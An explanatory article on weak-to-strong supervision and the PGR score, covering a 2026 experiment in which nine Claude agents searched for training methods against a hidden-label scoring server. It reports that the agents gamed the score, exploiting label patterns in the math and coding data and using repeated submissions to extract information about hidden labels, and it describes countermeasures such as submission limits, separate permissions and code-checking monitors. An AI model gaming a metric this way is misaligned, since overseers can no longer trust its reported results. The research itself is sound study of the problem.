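# AI agents searching for weak-to-strong supervision methods, scored by performance gap recovered

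## Defining the problem and its score

Weak-to-strong supervision is a problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A strong model learns a task from a weaker model's labels, some of them wrong, and researchers measure how close it comes to the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. A team at OpenAI posed the problem in December 2023 as a small-scale stand-in for a situation that worried them, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual score is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which is 0 when the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents (language models that run their own research loop with tools) in an Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong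 Researcher*. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on one dataset, compared with 0.23 for human researchers.

### Why a small model plays the human

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of intricate code and no rater can tell whether the code is safe to run. Humans will be "weak supervisors" relative to such a model, according to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

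If no human can grade a task, experimenters have no correct answers to show whether a training method worked. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having a small model stand in for the human and a large model stand in for the superhuman system, on a task whose answers people know. The experimenters withhold those answers from the large model during training, then use them to test it.

### The procedure

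SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, is one example. Burns and colleagues turned it and 21 other language datasets into yes-or-no problems, in which the model reads a question and a candidate answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Right and wrong answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%. The experiment has four steps.

1. The experimenters split the training data in half, keeping items that share a question or a passage together. They train a small pretrained model on the first half with true labels. This is the *weak teacher*.
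2. The weak teacher labels the second half, which it has never seen. Its labels are probabilities (say, 0.7 that the answer is correct), and some of them point the wrong way.
3. A larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, trains on the second half with only the teacher's labels.
4. A fresh copy of the larger model trains on true labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The experimenters give all three models the same test and score the answers against true labels. Using true labels in step 1 is fair because they only give the teacher some competence at the task, as schooling does for a human rater, and the student is never trained on them.

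Keeping true labels from influencing the student takes care, because they can leak in through decisions that seem harmless, such as when to stop training. A student often improves for a while and then gets worse as it starts to learn its teacher's mistakes, so the stopping point matters a good deal. Burns and colleagues stopped when the student agreed best with *weak* labels on held-out data. They also tested stopping at the moment of highest true accuracy, which is illegitimate because it uses the true labels. This raised PGR on the language tasks by a further 10 percentage points without any change to how the student learned.

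### The score

The formula is

PGR = (method's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A method with a PGR of 0.23 closes 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points of the gap and scores 64.6%, while a method with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%. One point of accuracy equals 0.05 of PGR here. If the gap were only 5 points, one point would equal 0.2 of PGR, so the same error in measuring accuracy changes PGR more when the gap is smaller.

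EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that repeated the experiments in 2024, points out that a student scores exactly 0 if it copies its teacher perfectly, including the teacher's mistakes. This is slightly odd, because in most machine learning a model that predicts its labels perfectly on new data has fully succeeded.

A PGR below 0 means that the student did worse than its teacher. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 teach Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The teacher scored 64.91%. With one of the training methods they compared, the student scored 62.22%, for a PGR of −0.11.

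| Case | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, low score | 60.0% | 64.6% | 80.0% | 0.23 |
| Illustration, high score | 60.0% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 0.97 |
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 student (Burns and colleagues) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Image recognition, ViT-B/8 student (Burns and colleagues) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 teacher (Lang and colleagues) | 64.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% | −0.11 |

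In the two image-recognition rows, both students learned from the same teacher, an old vision network called AlexNet. The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the other but has a lower PGR, because it had a larger gap to recover. PGR therefore compares methods fairly only when the teacher, the strong model and the test stay the same.

Scores above 1 are also possible, because the ceiling is the accuracy of one model trained on true labels with one recipe. A method that also improves the recipe, by picking better training examples or averaging several models, can exceed it. Burns and colleagues had to account for this when they gave their student an extra round of training on unlabelled dialogues. The extra round also helped models trained on true labels, so they retrained the ceiling model with the same step before computing PGR. With the old ceiling, PGR would have included a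 gain that came from the extra training rather than from weak supervision.

PGR also doesn't show whether a practitioner would do better to train the strong model directly on the few true labels used to train the weak teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure for this, the *outperforming ratio*. It is the error of a strong model trained on those true labels divided by the error of the student trained on weak ones, with both errors measured above the lowest error possible. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the true labels gives the lower error.

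### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student may outperform its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from pretraining. A large pretrained model has learned enough from text to have a decent internal notion of whether an answer to a science question is right. The teacher's labels are correct more often than not, so they tend to agree with that notion, and the student may learn to use it before it learns the quirks of the teacher's errors. With unlimited data, the student would learn to predict exactly what the teacher would answer, and would score 0. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to use knowledge it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. EleutherAI explains the same idea in Bayesian terms, saying that the labels are better evidence for "whatever the teacher would say" than for the truth, but the student begins with a strong prior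 in favour of the truth.

Burns and colleagues tested this account by changing how easy the teacher is to copy. In one experiment, they added a sentence to every question stating the teacher's label, so that copying took no skill. Average PGR under plain training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. In another, they made labels with as many mistakes as a weak teacher's but distributed the mistakes at random. The student had no pattern of errors to learn, and it ended up far more accurate than its labels. The student's performance therefore depends at least as much on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes as on the teacher's accuracy.

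In a third experiment, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the strong model's internal activations, using true labels. Its accuracy averaged 72% across several language tasks. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels alone, a new classifier trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The weak labels had made the right concept easier for a linear classifier to extract, but the model's own answers did not make full use of it.

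Theorists have since worked out a clean version of the mechanism. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that, among the teacher's mistakes, only those that the strong model can express through its main internal representations affect what it learns. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the geometry. Take a student that can represent only the functions in some space *S*, and suppose that learning amounts to projecting the labels onto *S*. The teacher's error *e* splits into a part inside *S* and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras

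‖e‖² = ‖e inside S‖² + ‖e outside S‖²

The student inherits the inside part and drops the outside part. If the truth lies in *S*, the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by exactly ‖e outside S‖². Equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students with very different errors. In Li and Cai's two-dimensional example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The proofs cover squared error and linear learners, and a fully fine-tuned language model is not a linear learner, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they predict the result of any real experiment.

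If weak-to-strong training works mostly by elicitation, the teacher may sometimes contribute very little. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method, internal coherence maximization, that uses no teacher. In its scalable form, the pretrained model labels the data itself, and a program repairs labels that contradict one another. The program then divides the data into portions, trains the model on all but one, and relabels the one left out, cycling through all the portions several times. The labels gradually move towards a set in which each is predictable from the rest. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and other label-free methods have matched training on true labels. On any task where that holds, a PGR near 1 is mostly evidence about what the strong model already knew.

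Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The first is that today's large models were not trained on the outputs of small models, so they are rather bad at imitating them, and larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes. A superhuman model trained on enormous amounts of human text would probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, and the experiment that put the teacher's verdict in the question gives some indication of what would happen then. The second, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the strong model's pretraining text includes good human answers to questions much like those in the test. Knowledge beyond any human's would not appear in such text and might be harder to draw out. In the image-recognition experiment, a partial check on this worry, the strong models had never seen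 a classification label in pretraining and still recovered around half of the gap.

### What human researchers achieved

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Their results depended heavily on the kind of task.

The language datasets went best. Plain training on weak labels typically recovered about half of the gap between a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4, though with the very smallest teacher and the largest student the median was only about 0.25. A *confidence loss* raised that last figure to nearly 0.8. The idea is to let the student back its own judgement against the teacher's:

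L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's predicted probability, f_w is the teacher's label, f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for missing a target. The sum has the same effect as training towards a weighted average of the two targets. If the teacher gives "correct" a probability of 0.3, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and α is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The student is then trained towards "correct" on an example that the teacher labelled as probably incorrect. In the experiments α rose from 0 over the first fifth of training, so that the student learned mainly from the teacher's labels at first. The rounding threshold moved so that exactly half of each batch counted as "correct", which relies on the experimenters having balanced the classes. When the gap between teacher and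 student was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size and near 0 for the smallest teachers, and it fell as the student got larger. Training in stages, with a small model teaching a medium one and the medium one teaching a larger one, helped on the puzzles but did little for the language tasks.

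Results were worst on reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. Of the three task types, this is the closest to how developers align models, and the agents of 2026 did their search on the same kind of task. Plain training recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The extra training on unlabelled dialogues added about 10–20%. The researchers reached 30% or 40% only when they also stopped training at the best moment, which is not a legitimate method.

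They also ran quick trials of many other ideas, without careful tuning, and gave up on most of them, including averaging weights over the course of training, stronger regularisation, and adding noise to the labels. Keeping only the examples on which the teacher was most confident helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping by 70 or 80%.

EleutherAI then studied the question with open models, using the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be informative. On the other 21, plain training always gave a positive PGR, computed from ROC AUC (how well a model ranks correct items above incorrect ones) instead of accuracy. To improve on plain training, the group had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, tried alternative losses, fitted simple classifiers to the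 student's activations, and used those classifiers to relabel the data or discard the tenth that looked most suspect. None of these methods helped consistently. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135, which is weak evidence of a typical benefit.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. PGR can still be below 1 in that case, because true labels can also teach the ceiling model new things, which a weak teacher can't elicit from a strong model that never learned them. EleutherAI also offers another explanation, which is that in the original OpenAI results the confidence loss made little difference at comparable model sizes and helped substantially only across much larger gaps between the weak and strong models.

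Human-designed methods from 2025 and 2026 have higher reported scores, but several draw on more than the weak teacher. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) improves first the labels and then the questions, and finds that each stage raises PGR. Lang and colleagues train the strong model to predict whether it knows an answer, keep its own labels where it probably does, and use the teacher's elsewhere. With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and Qwen-14B as the student, they raise PGR over plain training from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ, and from 0.21 to 0.45 on the reading-comprehension set CosmosQA. Their predictor needs true labels from another dataset.

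*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the most striking figures. A small network reads the teacher's internal state, estimates whether each label is right, and passes on only the most trustworthy ones. This network also learns from true labels, usually those of a related benchmark. In the general-knowledge and mathematics experiments, students trained this way recover between 89% and 114% of the gain that true labels would have given. The paper measures this recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's. In one setting, the teacher scores 52.6% and the much larger student scores 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after plain training on weak labels, 87.1% with filtering, and 87.0% with true labels. Those accuracies give a PGR of 0.78 for the untrained student and 0.97 for plain training, compared with 0 and 0.87 on the paper's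 measure. A PGR of 0.97 should therefore be judged against the scores of plain training and the untrained student on the same data.

*Allspark* (2026) surveys the field and observes that newer methods often transfer a change the weak model has learned rather than its answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) improve a small model with reinforcement learning, compare the probabilities it gives to each word before and after, and reward a stronger model for shifting in the same direction. Their 7-billion-parameter student began at 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, above its teacher's 51.3%. Copying the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while transferring the shift raised it to 63.1%. They report no PGR, and the student benefited indirectly from true labels because its teacher was trained on problems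 with checkable answers.

### Why the problem suits agents

A weak-to-strong supervision experiment produces a numerical score, whereas most alignment research needs someone to read the result and judge whether it amounts to progress. Wen and colleagues call problems that can be scored this way "outcome-gradable", and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the agent experiment, says the company chose this one because it is unusually well suited to automation. Experiments are also quick. They need no human participants, which Burns and colleagues had already counted as an advantage, and a training run with the small models in the Anthropic experiment takes less than two hours. An agent can have an idea, train a student, submit its predictions and get back a PGR without anyone reading anything, then change the method and repeat, keeping whatever raises the score.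 Researchers call this *hill-climbing*. Human researchers do it too. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times as they worked, and as a precaution they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

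## Building the testbed and running the agents

Before running the agents, Wen and colleagues had to choose two models, data to train and test them on, existing methods as baselines for the agents to beat, and a way to score the agents' work without showing them the answers. They have released the code, datasets and baselines, so other groups can run agents in the same environment.

### The two models

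The weak teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base, both open-weight models from Alibaba. The teacher has half a billion parameters and has had some training as a chatbot. The student has eight times as many parameters and is more than a year newer. It is a base model, meaning that it was released after pretraining without further training to follow instructions.

The researchers wanted a large gap in ability between the teacher and the student, because PGR is less reliable when the gap is small. The teacher also had to do better than guessing on their datasets. If it scored 50% on a balanced two-way choice, its labels would be no better than random, and the student could improve only by ignoring them. Finally, training had to be fast, and each fine-tuning run with this pair takes less than two hours. Anthropic adds that its Fellows programme, under which the team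 did part of the work, uses open-weight models for every project.

Speed matters more here than in most experiments because hill-climbing consists of many runs in a row. The nine agents worked for about 800 hours in total, or nearly 90 hours each, which is enough for around 45 two-hour runs per agent. If the model had taken a day to train, each agent could have finished only three or four runs.

Using small models, though, made some kinds of method unlikely to work. Wen and colleagues report that directions involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning (putting worked examples in the prompt) mostly failed at this size. They think more capable models might do better with them.

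A follow-up project from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, turned similar considerations into numerical cut-offs. Teams of five Claude agents looked for training methods that reduce a particular failing in a small open model, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The project paired a model with a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and the benchmark had at least 25 independently graded items. The upper limit leaves room for improvement. The lower limit is there because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability altogether, in which case no change to its behaviour will help. For a weak-to-strong experiment with two-way choices, the lower limit on the teacher's score would have to be above 0.5.

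### The data

Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, in all of which the model makes a two-way choice.

| Testbed | What the model judges | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
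| Coding verification | Whether a program is correct | TACO, easy to medium problems | TACO, medium-hard to very hard problems |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain chatbot replies and people's judgements of them, while RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are benchmarks for reward models. DAPO-Math-17K contains about 17,000 competition-style problems, and TACO contains programming problems with difficulty ratings.

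Each testbed has one set of data for training the teacher, one for training the student, and two for testing. The in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the out-of-distribution test set covers the same task with data from a different or harder source. A student that has only learned the habits of the people who judged the HelpSteer replies could do well on more HelpSteer data but should do worse on RM-Bench. The PGR figures for the chat task cover both kinds of test data.

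The researchers worked hard to remove easy ways to guess the labels. In the coding data, balancing the labels overall was not enough. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and 80% of solutions to the easy problems are correct, compared with 20% for the hard ones. Correct and incorrect solutions are then equally common overall, but a model that answers "correct" whenever a problem looks easy scores 80% without reading the solutions. The team therefore balanced the labels at every difficulty level, which lowers that model's score to 50%. They also took solutions from several language models, so that any one model's writing style would reveal less about the label, and made sure that memorised pretraining text would not be enough to solve the tasks.

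With these precautions in place, most baseline methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. This is decent evidence that the tasks are hard for known methods, but weaker evidence that the data has no exploitable patterns left, because the people who tuned the baselines weren't looking for any.

The agents did find such patterns in the math and coding data, and could solve both tasks without the weak labels or the strong model's own knowledge. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat data for hill-climbing and kept the other two testbeds for checking whether finished methods transfer. They describe the chat data as more resistant to this kind of exploitation. A likely reason is that an agent can test a program by running it, but has no similar way to check which of two replies a person would prefer.

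### The baselines

Two of the authors hand-tuned four methods from earlier papers, and the team added a fifth that involves no training. To see how the methods differ, suppose that in one training example the weak teacher compares two replies, A and B, and gives A a 55% chance of being better.

The plain method from the previous section trains the student on every label the weak teacher produces, so the student learns to favour A here.

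Training on *confident* weak labels keeps only the examples where the teacher's probability is close to 0 or 1, so it drops this example, at 55%. The student gets less data, but the labels should contain fewer mistakes. The risk is that the teacher is most confident on the easiest examples, from which the student learns the least.

Unsupervised elicitation does not use the teacher's 55%. The strong model supplies the labels itself, and the version in this experiment starts from its zero-shot answers, which it gives without worked examples in the prompt. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, an automatic summary of the released code's documentation, the researchers left a version with worked examples out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at learning from examples in a prompt.

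Critic training instead uses reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher judge the two replies. If a critique points out a factual error in A that the teacher had missed, the teacher might change its verdict to B. This is closer to how people might supervise a stronger system, since they could ask it to point out the problems in its own work.

Zero-shot prompting means asking the untrained student which reply is better. The team used an optimised prompt that Anthropic already had for its own base models. The resulting score is the baseline against which any trained student's PGR should be judged.

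The list of methods is broader than the one in the OpenAI experiments. Wen and colleagues accept any method that improves the strong model's performance without true labels, whether or not it works by generalising from the teacher's labels. Unsupervised elicitation therefore qualifies, even though it doesn't use the teacher.

### The scoring server

The agents have no access to the true labels for the training or test data. An agent trains a student, runs it on the test questions and sends the predictions to a remote scoring server. The server compares them with the labels it holds and returns a PGR.

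The released code can run an agent as an ordinary process on the user's own machine, inside a Docker container (a sealed-off software environment) on that machine, or on rented cloud computers. SourcePulse repeats a warning that the ordinary process may not isolate the agent well enough to keep it from the true labels. Results from that mode are fine for debugging but shouldn't count as evidence.

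Agents could make unlimited submissions, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the score easier to game, because each PGR returned contains a little information about the hidden labels. They found that a limit suppressed the problem only when it was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. A limit of 10 would also have left them with almost no feedback for improving their methods.

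Chen and colleagues used a stricter setup in the August project. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a file of predictions, and a separate program tested the model on examples the agents never saw. The data for the final generalisation check belonged to a different user account, which the agents' processes had no permission to read. The agents therefore couldn't adjust their answers to individual test questions, which was possible in the April experiment.

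### The agents and their tools

The research team was nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment where it could write and run code without disturbing the others. Human researchers used a dashboard to start and watch experiments.

Each agent began with some background information about training and running models, a library of common functions for doing both, and working code for the baselines. This saved it from spending its first day rebuilding things that already existed. It also had tools for three kinds of communication with the world outside its sandbox:

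- submitting predictions to the scoring server and receiving a PGR
- posting findings to a forum that all nine agents could read
- uploading snapshots of its code to a shared store and downloading other agents' snapshots.

The forum and the code store were outside the sandboxes because an agent with full control of its own environment could delete important records by accident.

Wen and colleagues let the agents decide what order to work in. For example, an agent that starts from the suggestion to reweight the training data might read the forum and find a post reporting that the untrained student often changes its verdict when the two replies swap places. It could then hypothesize that the teacher's label is more likely to be right when the untrained student agrees with it in both orders. If so, giving those examples more weight should help.

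The agent has no true labels, so it can't check the hypothesis directly, but it can run some quick tests. It runs the untrained student on a few hundred examples and counts how many meet the condition. If only 2% did, the new weights would hardly change the training, and the agent could drop the idea within minutes. Suppose 40% do. The agent then trains on a small part of the data to check that nothing breaks, starts a full run of an hour or two, and submits the student's predictions. The server returns a score of 0.31, up from 0.24 without the weights.

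The agent doesn't yet know which part of its idea produced the result, so it runs the experiment again, asking only for agreement in the original order, and gets 0.30. The swapping adds little or nothing, so the agent removes it. Repeating a removal like this for each component is called an *ablation study*, and the agents did many of them. The agent then posts the result to the forum, including the part that didn't help, uploads its code and looks for the next thing to try.

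Human researchers work in much the same way, but they rarely publish what didn't help. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents' logs record every failed idea and useless setting by default, and they suggest that later agents could search those logs or train on them.

### Different starting points

Nine copies of one model with the same tools will tend to have the same ideas. To prevent this, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. For example, it recommended that one agent use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and that another think about reweighting the data. The agents had to turn these hints into actual methods.

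The researchers also ran a team of nine agents without the directions to see whether the directions mattered. The directed team's PGR rose faster and ended higher, at 0.97. Anthropic reports that the undirected team's best PGR was almost triple the human baseline, so it was a little below 0.69.

The researchers' explanation is that the undirected agents stopped exploring. They measured this with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of things is spread over categories. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods, and everything else. At each step of the search, the entropy is

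H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of active agents whose idea belongs to family i. Suppose that six of the nine agents are working on self-training (teaching the student with its own predictions), two on distillation and one on ensembles. The shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the three terms come to 0.39 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.22 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.3, so the team has as much variety as if it were spread evenly over 2.3 families.

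| Ideas of nine agents | Entropy | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different families | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Three families, three agents in each | 1.58 bits | 3 |
| Six, two and one | 1.22 bits | 2.3 |
| All in one family | 0 bits | 1 |

Entropy can fall towards the end of an experiment just because some agents have finished, since the maximum is 3.17 bits for nine agents but only 2.32 for five. Wen and colleagues dropped the late steps with fewer than five agents still working.

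The undirected agents quickly crowded into a few families, self-training above all. The researchers call this *entropy collapse*. The directed team remained spread out.

This comparison involves only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team were not independent because they read the same forum. One lucky discovery could raise the scores of all nine. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling the agents, but this doesn't measure how much a second directed team would have differed from the first. The gap between just under 0.69 and 0.97 is large enough to take seriously, though a few repetitions would make it more convincing.

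Chen and colleagues did repeat a similar test on a different problem and found no benefit. Their agents tried to make the small model Phi-4-mini more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. The researchers compared teams of five agents given no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, and ran each setup seven times. The three groups' average scores stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

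The entropy figures suggest why. Teams with five different ideas did start out broader, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. Within about 20 methods the difference had disappeared, and in the second half of the search all three groups were at around 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to about 1.3 families. (These entropies describe a moving window of recent methods over eight families, so they aren't directly comparable with the April ones.)

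The two experiments differ in several ways. The August agents used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them could read a survey of the relevant literature before they started. They also received complete proposals from human researchers, with instructions to implement them faithfully before trying anything else, whereas the April agents received only a hint. Vague directions may help while detailed ones don't, better agents may need less help, or the April result may have been partly luck. No one has run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

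Low diversity might also do less harm than the phrase "entropy collapse" suggests. In Chen and colleagues' searches on ten alignment failures, scores kept improving while diversity drifted slightly down. But a search typically reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter, and on most of the failures the agents later settled on a single mechanism. A search is supposed to converge on something that works, but converging does damage if it happens before the agents have tried the alternatives.

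Another way to keep a search broad is to require novelty. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if another model, after checking the literature, rated it sufficiently surprising. This raised the novelty of the winning methods well above that of the human proposals. The score the agents were optimising improved on sycophancy and was about the same on power-seeking, the other failure tested. But in separate conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power-seeking.

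People contributed more to this research than the choice of directions. The undirected team nearly tripled the human score without directions, but both teams depended on people to choose the models, balance the labels, build the scoring server and notice that two of the three datasets were unsafe to optimise against. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move towards this kind of work. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives the directions too much credit. He treats choosing them as the only meaningful human role in this research, and writes that it will be gone once machines can propose good directions of their own.

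### Workflow, choosing ideas and sharing results

The team's other lessons about running agents come from development logs. Wen and colleagues say they saw consistent patterns over many development runs but didn't validate them at full scale, and they report no scores for them. The lessons are therefore best read as advice from people who have built one of these systems.

An early version of the system had a fixed workflow, in which an agent proposed ideas, wrote a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained fully, analysed the results and started again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the fixed steps pushed the agent through planning and into a full training run before it had found out whether the assumption was true. Agents without a workflow tended to design a small experiment first and commit to full training only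 if it succeeded.

In the August project, Chen and colleagues nonetheless went back to a fairly fixed routine. Each agent reads the literature survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its favourite as a short paper without results. A monitoring model then checks the code, the agent trains for about half an hour, and the score goes on the leaderboard. Every round begins in a fresh session, with a file of notes to carry over what the agent has learned. The routine is partly meant for oversight. The write-up lets a person understand what an agent tried, and because the agent has to finish it before seeing any result, it can't invent a rationale afterwards. The researchers did not compare this routine with letting agents work freely, so how much it reduces performance is unknown. The shorter training runs may make the routine less of a burden,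 since a bad assumption wastes half an hour instead of two hours.

The April team also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, but this worked much worse than giving them vague directions. The pool leaned heavily towards a few themes, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work. Wen and colleagues give the example that modelling the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but do worse than simple self-distillation. An agent that comes up with ideas as it goes can drop a bad one after the first discouraging result, whereas an agent working through a list keeps spending computing time on it.

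Automated research often uses *evolutionary search* to choose what to try next. A program keeps a population of methods, selects some of them according to their scores, makes modified copies and repeats. It can force variety by favouring directions that have received little attention, even when their scores are low. But its only information about how a method performed is the score. If a method gets a negative PGR because its gradients exploded, meaning that the updates to the model became so large that training failed, an evolutionary program may abandon the whole direction. A language model can read the training log, identify the problem, lower the learning rate and run the method again, which may show that the method was good but its learning rate was too high.

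For this reason, Wen and colleagues preferred to let the language model decide what to try next. They add that an agent's judgement should improve with each new model, while a fixed selection rule stays the same. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because it doesn't address variety, which they grant is an advantage of evolutionary search and which their undirected agents lacked. They gave each agent its own direction to restore some of that variety.

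The last lesson is about how agents read one another's findings. Of the three arrangements the team tried, the best was copying every finding into every agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse them like its own files. The other two were a remote database that agents could search by keyword and a remote search service that accepted more open-ended requests. The open-ended service was disappointing because agents still sent it what amounted to keywords. An agent has to know what it is looking for to write a good query, so it may miss the most useful finding if it had no reason to ask about it.

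Sharing findings at all probably helps too, although the evidence is thin. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a search for ways to reduce sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, down from 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than the gap between these two. Agents with a literature survey but no internet access reached 29.4%, compared with 23.3% for agents that had both, and this difference is probably noise too, since losing internet access is unlikely to have made them better researchers.

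### Whether the methods became more complicated

Long searches can produce methods that work only because they combine dozens of small adjustments that each happened to raise the score on one dataset. Such methods are hard to reproduce and unlikely to work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues checked for this by tracking three measures of complexity during the search: Claude's rating of the code, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines of pseudocode needed to describe the method.

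Early in the search, complexity and PGR rose together. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity stayed almost level. The researchers attribute this to the ablation studies, in which agents removed most of the components that contributed nothing. Some useless parts probably survived, so the measures probably overstate the complexity of the parts that work.

In the August project, complexity didn't level off in the same way. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each method's complexity from 1 to 100 and found that it rose over time for every alignment failure. More complex methods also scored higher, but mostly because both complexity and scores increased as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship was weaker or even reversed, so there is little sign that the added complexity raised the scores.

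Levelling off is evidence against one kind of overfitting, the slow accumulation of tricks. It is much weaker evidence that a method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the data, because a rule that exploits one can be very short. For example, one agent working on the math data only needed to pick the most common answer to each problem.

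## How the methods the agents found work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in words and pseudocode. The agents developed all five on the chat data, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. None of them is the method that reached 0.97, which the write-up doesn't explain. SourcePulse's summary of the released code lists only the baselines. Anthropic's announcement mentions an unsuccessful trial of the agents' "most effective method" on Claude Sonnet 4, but Wen and colleagues say the trial used the EM-based method, which scored 0.78 on the chat data.

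The methods differ most in how much they rely on the teacher's labels rather than the strong model's existing knowledge, which affects how to interpret a high PGR.

### Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy

The method with a PGR of 0.93 begins by reading an answer from the strong model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. Training a probe normally requires true labels, but *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train one without any, using *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

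CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and record the model's activations for each version. From every "Yes" version they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word the text ends with. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

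L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

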